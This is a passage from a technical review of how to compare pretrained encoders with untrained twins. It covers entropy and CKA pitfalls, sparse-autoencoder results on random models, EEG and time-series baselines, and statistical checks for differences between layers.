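Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which the model predicts each item from the ones before it. Their best evidence is AIM, a transformer that predicts image patches in order and had the same dip. They describe this as a departure from the four vision encoders they tested, which were trained in other ways. But AIM differs from those encoders in more than its training objective. They also compared Llama 3 with two versions adapted to attend in both directions. Prompt entropy was higher in one and lower in the other, so the direction of attention alone does not determine the curve.

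Across checkpoints of Pythia-410M from step 1 to step 143,000, entropy in the middle layers fell steadily, while the lowest layers changed little after the first phase. The dip therefore developed from a much flatter curve. A model after one step is practically untrained, so this amounts to a comparison with a single untrained twin, and the training difference in entropy is negative in the middle of the network. The checkpoints cover only Pythia. Without a similar comparison for BERT, we can't tell from its high, even curve whether training raised its entropy, lowered it or left it unchanged.

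In *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier version of the work that did not include BERT, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing share of the tokens in 1,000 passages with random ones. Pythia's entropy rose, especially in the first few layers. Replacing tokens with copies of a single token lowered it, mostly in the middle layers. Meaningless text can therefore have higher entropy than real text, which confirms that the measure reflects variety rather than content.

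The evidence linking entropy to task scores is also mixed. On 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, some middle layer nearly always did better than the last one. Averaged over the tasks, Pythia-410M's best layers scored 53.3% and its last layer 49.8%. In the 2025 paper, all the measures had strong associations with Pythia's scores across layers, but entropy was not among the three strongest. That analysis used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so does not show whether higher entropy goes with better or worse scores. In the 2024 paper, entropy in Llama3-8B had a correlation of −0.43 with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, so layers with lower entropy tended to do better. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship.

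A single model has only a few dozen layers, and both entropy and task scores usually change smoothly with depth, so they can easily correlate by accident. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model with the same architecture would show how much of the association comes from depth alone.

### When a few large numbers make the pattern

The formula for matrix entropy does not subtract the mean, so a vector that all tokens share counts as one very large direction. This can make the entropy change from layer to layer even in an untrained model. By the earlier calculation, the average similarity between token vectors in an untrained BERT-base rises from 0.34 to 0.60 over the twelve layers. For a text of 128 tokens, the uncentred participation ratio therefore falls from about 8 to about 3, which looks like strong compression. With the mean subtracted, the ratio starts at about 109 and should change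 very little.

A single dimension can have the same effect. Suppose one of a layer's 768 independent dimensions has a standard deviation 30 times that of the others. That dimension has 54% of the total variance, and the participation ratio drops from 768 to 3.4. If two layers share this dimension and are unrelated in the other 767, their CKA in a large sample is 0.999. Standardising the layers, which means dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, lowers their CKA to 0.001.

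Another possible cause is that trained models can have unusually long token vectors at a few positions. If one of 128 tokens has a vector 50 times as long as the rest, the participation ratio is about 1.1, however varied the other tokens are. This might explain part of Pythia's dip. Skean and colleagues found that entropy falls mainly where the residual connection adds a sublayer's output to the existing vector, and a few extreme values carried along by these connections would have that effect. BERT normalises each vector after the addition, which limits how long it can become.

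| Possible cause | Effect on entropy | Effect on CKA | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vector shared by all tokens | Lowers it if the vectors are not centred | None, because CKA subtracts the mean | Subtract the mean |
| A few dimensions with very large variance | Lowers it | Makes the score depend mostly on those dimensions | Standardise each dimension |
| A few very long token vectors | Lowers it even after centring | Makes the score depend mostly on those tokens | Drop them, or scale every vector to length 1 |

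If a pattern disappears under one of these checks, it came from the feature that the check removed. The pattern is not necessarily an error, since training may have produced the large dimension and later layers may use it. Standardising also has drawbacks, because it magnifies dimensions that hardly vary and makes the result depend on how the vectors are rotated. It misses a dominant direction that is spread over many dimensions, which the researcher can test for by removing the largest principal component instead. The researcher needs to apply the same check to the pretrained encoder, the untrained twin and the random tensors.

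## Cases where an untrained model scored as well as the pretrained one

When a pretrained model and an untrained model with the same architecture get nearly the same score, pretraining may have added little, or the measure may not detect what it added. The cases in this section come from decoder-only language models and from encoders for brain signals and other time series, so they are only indirect evidence about text encoders such as BERT.

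### Explaining the features of a random language model

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, only a few of which are active in any one vector. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept. A dictionary can have more than 100,000 latents, so a language model usually writes the explanations. For each latent, it describes what the passages that activate the latent have in common.

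Heap and colleagues compared trained and untrained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The untrained models were the step-0 checkpoints and two versions with randomly redrawn weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears. The random models use the same embedding for every occurrence of a token.

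Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The autoencoders' reconstructions showed a similar pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

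Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the input may already combine a few active features out of many, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed but the feature activations z have not, so an autoencoder can still find the same features. The other possible reason is that random layers make their output sparser. On artificial data, autoencoders needed far less activity to describe inputs with a few active features than to describe Gaussian noise. After a random two-layer network processed both, the gap was much smaller. Heap and colleagues leave open which reason matters more in transformers.

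One further measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token type t, and the token entropy is:

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on the word "small" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is spread equally over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise.

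In a Pythia-6.9B model with trained embeddings but randomly redrawn weights in its transformer blocks, one sampled latent at layer 12 responded to "small" and another at layer 24 responded to "tasks". In the model at step 0, before any training, a latent at layer 12 responded to "trainers", meaning both the people and the shoes. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 responded to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

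One objection to treating the scores as a tie is that random models yield mostly single-token features, which are easy to explain because the explanation only has to name the word. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that average explanation scores fail to show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra.

Token entropy can't replace the explanation score, however, because the noise control had the highest entropy. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had latents active on many different tokens that still had good explanations, so the two measures are most informative together. Even together, they would miss some learned features. For example, a latent active on "bank" only in texts about money would have zero entropy, although it depends on context.

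### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They used three baselines:

- The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values.
- The encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, stay at their random starting values.
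- The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They trained the autoencoders mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a decoder-only model, and report these scores:

| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
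| Editing a fact through the latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because the dictionary can still learn a good deal. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned part of length 0.6. By comparison, two unrelated random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

These results show that the usual scores depend surprisingly little on how freely the autoencoder can learn. They don't measure the effect of pretraining, because every version of the autoencoder was applied to the same trained language model.

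Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so this failure may affect their results less.

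### Two comparisons that found a difference

EleutherAI, a research group, has released autoencoders for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and for a randomly initialised copy of it. Both sets used the same recipe, data and ten layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared the geometry of the two sets of dictionaries without using any text.

A dictionary with more directions (F) than dimensions (d) cannot keep all its features apart. Anyone who reads one feature with a linear probe also picks up some of the others, which engineers call cross-talk. Each feature has a leverage h_i, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for directions that stand further apart from the rest. The leverages always add up to d, and the least possible squared cross-talk for feature i is 1/h_i − 1. Borobia and colleagues compare a dictionary's total with the minimum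 for any dictionary of that shape:

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/h_i − F)

R is 1 when every feature has the same leverage, and it grows as the leverages become more uneven. These dictionaries have 64 times as many directions as dimensions. At that ratio, R is about 1.01 if half the features have 10% more leverage than average and half have 10% less.

R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy. It was higher for the trained model in all ten layers, with a minimum of 1.0105 and 1.0319 in the deepest layer. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the unevenness comes from what the model has learned, since fitting an autoencoder to a random model does not produce it. That is mostly right, but the fitting seems to produce a little unevenness, because the random copy scored higher than dictionaries of pure random numbers, which reached at most 1.0005.

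The comparison covers only one pair of models. Latents that are never active also affect R, so part of the difference could come from how many each model has. R also doesn't measure quality, since a dictionary that repeats the same set of perpendicular directions several times scores exactly 1 even though its duplicate features are indistinguishable.

*The Signs Were Always There* replies directly to the finding about random models. Its method uses no autoencoder and looks only at whether each number in a vector is positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, the researchers chose up to 50 example words and fed them to the model one at a time. If p⁺ is the share of example words for which a dimension is positive and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary, the dimension's score is:

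score = (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

The method in *The Signs Were Always There* counts a concept as found if at least one dimension scores 0.75 or higher. It found all or nearly all of the concepts in the trained models, but with random weights it found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral 7B. The paper concludes that the structure it detects requires training, and that the problem with autoencoders does not affect its method.

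The two findings are compatible because the concepts in this test cover many words. Random embeddings place "cat" no closer to "dog" than to "invoice", so a fully random model has no basis for grouping animals. It can still give each word a recognisable vector, which is all a single-token feature requires.

The control is weaker evidence about the layers than it appears, because the trained embedding tables alone were enough to find all 175 concepts in Gemma and Qwen 3.5-4B, and 163 of the 171 that could be tested in Mistral. A control with trained embeddings and random layers would be a much harder test of the layers, and many of the concepts might be found in it too. The published control also uses only one random draw per model.

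### Sleep stages and other brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* tested five public encoders pretrained on such recordings and a sixth that the researchers built. They cut the recordings into five-second windows, averaged each layer's vectors over the window and trained a linear probe on the averages. They used validation data to choose the layer, and repeated the procedure with untrained versions of the encoders. As a further baseline, they trained the probe on signal strength in five frequency bands at each electrode, without any encoder.

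The table shows two of the tasks. One is to identify which of five sleep stages a person is in. The other is to detect the P300, a brain response about a third of a second after a person notices something they were waiting for. Guessing would score 0.2 on the first task and 0.5 on the second.

| Encoder | Sleep, pretrained | Sleep, untrained | P300, pretrained | P300, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
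| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.742 | 0.684 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.641 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.568 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.581 |
| The researchers' own | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.795 | 0.763 |

For sleep, the untrained model scored higher than the pretrained one in three of the six cases, by 0.024 to 0.035. Two random initializations of the same untrained model typically differ by about as much, so it is safer to treat these cases as ties. For the P300, pretraining helped five of the six encoders.

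The untrained model probably matched the pretrained one on sleep staging because sleep stages differ in the strength of slow and fast brain waves. A probe can use this information if random layers pass it on, and the frequency bands alone scored 0.51 to 0.52. The bands scored only 0.59 on the P300, which depends more on the shape and timing of the signal, so there was more for pretraining to add.

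Architecture still mattered a great deal for the P300. The researchers' own encoder scored 0.763 without any training, higher than four of the five public encoders scored after pretraining. Because of a programming error, its first stage passed almost only very slow waves, which the researchers suggest happens to suit slow responses such as the P300.

On emotion recognition, the untrained versions of three of the six encoders also matched or beat the pretrained ones. But all the encoders scored between 0.136 and 0.174, where guessing would score 0.125, and all did worse than the frequency bands. With scores this close to guessing, a tie mostly shows that the probe found little information in either network.

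Similar probe scores on frozen pretrained and untrained encoders don't predict how the two will compare after the whole encoder is trained on the task. In detecting Alzheimer's disease, a probe did at least as well on pretrained LUNA as on the untrained version. After fine-tuning, the pretrained version scored 0.29 lower than the untrained one. The gap was smaller but remained when both used the same learning rate.

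### The same encoder on two clinical tasks

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the task. Zare probed REVE, a transformer with 69 million parameters, pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG. One task was to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 23 children, and the other was to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia in 1,187 recordings from South Korea.

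| Task | Pretrained REVE | Fully random REVE | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Dementia | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.734 |

Pretraining raised the score by about 0.10 on seizures and lowered it by about 0.10 on dementia. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the seizure result. REVE's lead over the hand-designed features is less certain, because the confidence interval runs from a deficit of 0.4 points to a lead of 11.2. The dementia score for hand-designed features comes from a separate analysis with different splits, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two. On a third task, telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the controls for REVE and for BIOT, a smaller transformer, did not establish where the models' apparent advantage came from.

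Zare also found that a linear probe on any of the five pretrained encoders could identify a recording's dataset with perfect accuracy. Pretrained vectors therefore contain a lot of information about who was recorded and how. This does not by itself explain the dementia result, since all those recordings belong to one dataset, but it means a probe trained on patients from one source and controls from another could score well without detecting any disease.

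### Time series of many kinds

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) ran a broader test in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*. They classified sequences from a public archive of 30 datasets, each with several measurements recorded in parallel. They compared seven pretrained models with five random initializations of each, froze every encoder, and averaged the accuracy of four classifiers.

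| Model | Pretrained | Random | Average gain in points | Datasets where pretraining won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 70.3% | 68.0% | 2.29 | 21 / 4 |
| MOMENT-Base | 69.8% | 68.4% | 1.43 | 17 / 9 |
| MOMENT-Large | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.76 | 16 / 10 |
| Mantis | 72.8% | 70.2% | 2.56 | 18 / 7 |
| MantisV2 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.58 | 16 / 10 |
| UniTS | 65.1% | 62.8% | 2.24 | 18 / 8 |
| NuTime | 62.6% | 57.4% | 5.19 | 21 / 5 |

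Across all 183 model-dataset pairs, the pretrained model scored higher than the untrained one in 127, lower in 53 and the same in three. The average gain from pretraining was small, at 2.58 points. Only NuTime's gain remained significant after correction for testing seven models, but the other models could still differ from their untrained versions. For MOMENT-Base, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 4.7.

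NuTime's large gain from pretraining is partly due to the low accuracy of its untrained version. Pretrained NuTime had the lowest accuracy of the seven pretrained models, and the untrained versions of five other models scored at least 5 points higher than it did. The difference between a model's pretrained and untrained accuracy measures how much training improved that model, so it can't show which model has the best representations.

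Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim suggest that large random networks provide useful collections of features. ROCKET, a time-series method, uses random features deliberately, passing the signal through many random filters and training a classifier on the results. On the 24 datasets that every method completed, ROCKET averaged 75.4%, ahead of the best pretrained model, Mantis, at 73.1%. The gain from pretraining on time series was largest for the smallest MOMENT model.

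### When ties are likely

An untrained encoder is most likely to match a pretrained one when the label is easy to read from the input and the untrained encoder changes that input only slightly. Suppose it turns an input x into x + εWx, where W is random and ε is small. As ε shrinks, the score of a linear probe on the output approaches that of the same probe on x. A pretrained encoder may score lower because it has learned to discard some of the input, as BERT's upper layers seem to do with sentence length.

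A high score for an untrained encoder can therefore reflect the task rather than the encoder. The simplest check is to run the probe directly on the input. For example, a random GPT-2 classified handwritten digits no better than a linear classifier on the pixels.

An untrained model can also match a pretrained one when the classifier is strong enough to learn what the model would have learned in pretraining. The results for time series only partly support this. Averaged over the seven models, pretraining added 2.33 points with linear classifiers and 2.83 with non-linear ones. For MOMENT-Large, the gain fell from 2.59 points with linear classifiers to 0.93 with non-linear ones, as expected, but for Mantis it rose from 1.15 to 3.97. Pretrained Mantis may contain useful information that a linear classifier can't extract.

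Using fewer labelled examples made the benefit of training clearer in the early work on recurrent text networks, but did not reliably do so for EEG. With 10% of the labels, the gap between the pretrained and untrained encoders grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained encoder was ahead in two of those five.

Ties may also occur when the pretraining data are far from the task. In 2022, Takagi studied transformers pretrained on language or images and then fine-tuned for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to control simulated robots from recorded attempts. After fine-tuning, the model that had started from random weights was estimated to hold more information about the data than the pretrained ones. Unlike in the other comparisons, the random model had also been trained before it was measured. Estimates of mutual information can change with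 the spread of the vectors, so the result does not show that the random start gave more useful representations.

Pretraining on similar data does not guarantee an advantage either. One of the EEG tasks was to tell normal from abnormal recordings in a hospital archive that had supplied pretraining data for most of the encoders. Some of the test recordings may have been included in that data. The untrained version still matched or beat the pretrained encoder in four of six cases, although these scores use the layer that did best on the test data. Using the frequency bands alone gave a score of about 0.85 on this task, which left little room for pretraining to help.

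## Deciding what a difference between layers shows

Many gaps between pretrained and untrained encoders are only a few points, and a score can change by as much with a different test set or a different random initialization of the untrained encoder. Researchers therefore have to check that a difference is real before interpreting it. Even a real difference supports only the claim that training changed how easily a probe can extract some property. Researchers need further experiments to determine whether the encoder learned grammar, computes it at a particular layer, or uses it.

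### Is the difference real?

Scores vary for at least four reasons, which matter for different claims.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Resample the test sentences | Anything about sentences outside the test set |
| Probe seed | Retrain the probe from other starting weights | Claims about a layer, beyond one trained probe |
| Random draw of the twin | Build several twins | Claims about what the architecture does without training |
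| Pretraining seed | Repeat the measurement on encoders pretrained from other starting weights | Claims about a way of pretraining, beyond one downloaded model |

An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of one point on 1,600 independent test items and 2.8 points on 200. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so it is safer to estimate the standard error by resampling whole sentences.

Changing a probe's random seed often has little effect on its accuracy. In a pilot test for *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), accuracy at naming grammatical relations had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.13 points in Arabic and 0.04 in German. But the difference between two layers can be almost as small as this variation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ELMo's first layer scored 0.17 points higher than its second with one seed and 0.10 points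 lower with another.

The random draw of the twin can matter more than either. Averaging over n test items, m twins and s pretrained encoders, the standard error (SE) of the training difference is roughly given by:

SE² ≈ σ²_items / n + σ²_twin / m + σ²_pre / s

Here σ_items measures how much the difference varies from item to item, and the other two terms measure how much scores vary between networks. If each network gets its own newly trained probe, those two terms also include the variation from probe seeds. For a claim about one particular pretrained encoder, the last term drops out.

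Suppose that only the pretrained encoder is right on 8% of 1,600 items and only the twin is right on 5%, a difference of 3 points. If we count only the variation from the test items, the standard error is 0.9 points and the difference looks convincing. But if twins varied as much as in the EEG study, where two draws differed by 0.030 on average, the standard error would be 2.8 points with one twin, 1.5 with five and 1.1 with twenty. With only one twin, a larger test set would barely reduce it.

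Varying the pretraining seed takes a lot of computing time, but Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT-base that differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. After fine-tuning, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage, perhaps partly because of small differences in the training set-up. A result from the original BERT alone may therefore not hold for BERT-style pretraining in general.

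This risk is probably greatest near the top of the network. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) aligned the layers of 25 BERTs that differed only in their random seed and measured the remaining distances. These were about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 across layers 7 to 12.

Sellam and colleagues also describe a way to combine two of these sources, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws a new set of seeds and a new set of test items from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary. If each twin has the starting weights of one of the pretrained encoders, the two should stay together in every draw. Otherwise the researcher draws encoders and twins separately. (The MultiBERTs release includes saved copies from during training for five of the models, but the earliest is from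 step 20,000, far too late to serve as an untrained twin.)

### The best layer looks too good

Papers often report the layer with the highest score, which inflates the result. If 12 layers are equally good and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best layer will look 0.016 better than the mean on average, because the largest of 12 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.63 standard deviations above its mean. The training difference contains noise from both networks, which raises this figure to 0.023.

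Using the same test items for every layer reduces the inflation of the best layer's score, since an unusually easy test set raises every layer's score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75 between layers, the inflation falls from 0.016 to 0.008. Running a separate significance test for each layer has a similar flaw. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%.

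The remedy is to choose the layer with one set of sentences and test it with another:

1. Split the held-out sentences into a selection set and a test set.
2. Find the layer with the largest training difference on the selection set.
3. Calculate the training difference at that layer on the test set, using the same sentences for both networks.
4. Resample the test sentences and the twins, say 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

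This gives a fair estimate for the chosen layer, but it doesn't show that layer 8 is better than layer 7. To show that, the researcher has to compare the two layers directly on the test set. If layer 8 scores higher in only 60% of the resamples, it is more accurate to say that the peak is somewhere in the upper half.

### What the three outcomes mean

If the pretrained encoder scores clearly higher than its untrained twin, training made the property easier to decode with that family of probes. The pretrained layer may not contain more information, and collapsed token vectors in the untrained twin can exaggerate the gap.

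A tie does not show that training did nothing. ELMo and its untrained counterpart had nearly equal part-of-speech scores although word identity was much easier to read from the untrained one. Gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose nine in ten words always have the same tag and the rest are ambiguous:

| | Unambiguous words | Ambiguous words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained twin | 96% | 50% | 91.4% |
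| Pretrained encoder | 93% | 77% | 91.4% |

In this example, training has greatly improved the tagging of ambiguous words, but the total score is unchanged. Scoring the two groups separately would show this improvement. A tie can also result from too little data. To claim that two scores are practically equal, the researcher should decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, perhaps one point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. An interval from −6 to 7 points is too wide to support the claim.

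When the pretrained encoder scores lower, training may have discarded some detail of the input or moved it to where the probe can't easily detect it. The clearest example so far was sentence length in BERT's upper layers, which Jawahar and colleagues explained as a trade-off for storing more complex information.

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, give a reason to doubt this. They pretrained BERT-base from scratch with five objectives, using the same text each time, and then probed the opening token at every layer:

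| Objective | What the model predicts | Sentence length accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | The hidden word, as in BERT | 73.9% |
| Altered words | Which words the researchers have moved or replaced | 90.1% |
| First character | The first character of the hidden word | 85.9% |
| Character codes | The sum of the hidden word's character codes, modulo 5 | 86.4% |
| Random labels | A random number from 0 to 4 | 93.6% |

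The loss of accuracy on sentence length is by far the largest in the masked-word model, so training in general does not cause it. Encoding complex information doesn't seem to cause it either. At layer 12, the model trained on altered words kept nearly all its accuracy on sentence length, and it scored higher than the masked-word model on seven of the eight other tasks, including the depth of the parse tree.

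To tell whether training discarded information or rearranged it, the researcher can try a stronger probe and read other positions. If a probe can still recover the sentence length from an average over all tokens, training has only moved the information away from the first token. If several kinds of probe fail at every position, the researcher can reasonably call the information discarded for practical purposes, although an unlimited decoder might still recover it.

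### Did the encoder learn about language?

A pretrained encoder differs from an untrained one with the same architecture in two ways. Its weights have been updated millions of times, and those updates depended on language. Alajrami and Aletras's random labels help separate the effects of these differences, because nothing in the text predicts the labels. Their first-character and character-code objectives are weaker controls than they appear, because a model can do well on either by working out the hidden word from its context, as BERT does.

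The table gives each model's best layer. The untrained scores come from Jawahar and colleagues, and the last column shows how close training on random labels comes to the masked-word score.

| Task | Untrained | Random labels | Masked words | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clauses swapped? | 50.3 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 86% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 29.8 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 84% |
| Top-level phrases, in order | 55.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 75% |
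| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.1 | 68.9 | 86.5 | 52% |
| Subject singular or plural | 67.4 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 35% |
| Tense of the main verb | 63.8 | 72.1 | 88.5 | 34% |
| Object singular or plural | 63.7 | 70.3 | 83.8 | 33% |
| One word replaced? | 50.6 | 50.4 | 61.7 | None |

On the first three tasks, most of the difference that training makes seems to require no learning about language. Detecting a replaced word, which requires knowing which word would fit, is the only task on which random labels gave no gain.

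These shares are rough, partly because they combine two studies. The masked-word model also had less training than the original BERT, which scored 78.7 on swapped clauses. Using that score instead lowers the share for random labels from 86% to 46%. The difference in learning rates has the opposite effect. The rate was twenty times lower for random labels than for masked words, which tends to make the share for random labels too low. In a smaller, eight-layer model with equal learning rates, random labels did as well as masked words on tense (86.1 against 85.9) and better on the number of the object (85.7 against 83.7). They still did worse on swapped neighbours and replaced words.

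Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the data and model size may matter more than the pretraining objective, and suggest that models mainly learn which words occur together. This suggestion seems plausible for the other objectives but is hard to reconcile with random labels, which do not reward learning anything about words. Marbut, Chandler and Wheeler (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of a Transformer's Latent Space Geometry*, propose that part of the benefit of pretraining comes from how the vectors are arranged, regardless of what the model has learned about language.

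To test this, Marbut and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of pretrained encoders and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. One measure of how unevenly the vectors cluster had a strong linear relationship with the average score. It also predicted the scores of many, but not all, models with unusual pretraining. But the noise damages both the geometry and any knowledge of language, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them mattered. The idea would still explain how training on random labels can help, since any training can change the geometry.

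### Nonsense sentences

Another way to test for grammar is to take away the meaning. A probe that links "dog" to "barks" may be relying on the fact that dogs bark. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in an English test set with made-up ones that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", so the correct parse trees stayed the same. Using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on both the original and altered test sets.

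One probe builds a tree and scores a point for each correct link between two words, ignoring the link's direction and label. On nonsense, its scores fell by an average of 15.4 points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline made from static word vectors and position vectors. The other probe estimates how many steps apart two words are in the tree, and is scored by the rank correlation between its estimates and the true distances. On nonsense, BERT's lead over a rule that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a rule that links each word to the next.

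The probes evidently used meaning as well as grammar, but this does not show that the encoders lack grammatical information. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the problem may lie in the probes, which were trained on normal sentences, so their training did not discourage them from using meaning. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense sentences, but there were not enough made-up words to do this. Made-up words also break into unusual word pieces, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input.

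A small drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences doesn't prove that an encoder has learned grammar either. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* builds its nonsense sentences from real words and includes a version of multilingual BERT with all its weights random. Probes on that model's middle layers correctly identified 58% to 65% of grammatical relations in five languages, and lost only 2 to 6 points on nonsense. An untrained encoder hasn't learned what sentences mean, so removing the meaning has little effect on the probes' accuracy. The pretrained encoder therefore shows learned grammar only if its probes score clearly higher than the untrained encoder's on the nonsense sentences.

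### Where a property emerges

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* claimed that BERT handles language in the order of a traditional processing system: parts of speech, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. A probe's score at one layer reflects the computation of every layer up to that point, so the layer where the score peaks may not be the one that computes the property. A layer can score well by passing on what earlier layers computed, and the curve can fall because later layers lose information unrelated to context.

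Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with the second problem. The ordinary context gain penalises a layer for losing what the word alone could tell. They instead give the probe both layers at once:

conditional gain = score of [layer 0; layer ℓ] − score of [layer 0; zeros]

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. Because layer 0 is always included, the conditional gain measures only what layer ℓ adds to it. In RoBERTa, the ordinary context gain for parts of speech declined in the later layers, but the conditional gain lasted much deeper into the network. The later layers were mostly losing information that was already in layer 0.

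The effect was smaller in ELMo, where the first layer's lead over the second in part-of-speech information shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, conditioning on layer 0 did not change the curves.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, replace layer 0 with the layer just below:

new at layer i = Acc([layer i; layer i − 1]) − Acc(layer i − 1)

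They set negative values to zero and divided each layer's value by the sum over all layers to get its share of the total gain. They applied this to monolingual BERTs in seven languages, using a small neural probe and averaging the results over ten seeds. The part-of-speech tasks separate words that have their most frequent tag from words that don't, such as "run" used as a noun if it is usually a verb. In the parsing tasks, the probe predicts the position of a word's head (its "parent") or of the parent's own head (its "grandparent"). The figures are averages over the seven models.

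| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer that adds the most | Share added by layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Other tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy usually peaked near the middle of the network, but the largest gains came in the first few layers. The less frequent tags, which depend more on context, reached their peak accuracy later than the more frequent tags but had their largest gain earlier. Ordering two tasks by the layer where accuracy peaks can therefore give the opposite result from ordering them by the layer with the largest gain.

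The results also varied a lot between models. Accuracy for the less frequent tags peaked at layer 4 in one language and layer 11 in another. These BERTs differ in training data and other details as well as language, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the variation. But the variation is a good reason not to infer a general order of processing from one model.

Setting negative values to zero turns noise into small apparent gains, which probably makes the upper layers' share look too large. That step is therefore unlikely to explain why the early layers dominate. The lack of an untrained copy of the model for comparison is a more serious problem. Layer 1 is the first layer in which a token's vector can depend on its neighbours, so some of the gain there might need no training. Untrained BERT averages the sentence only faintly, which suggests that this untrained gain is small,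 but an untrained ELMo achieved much of the trained network's context gain in its first layer.

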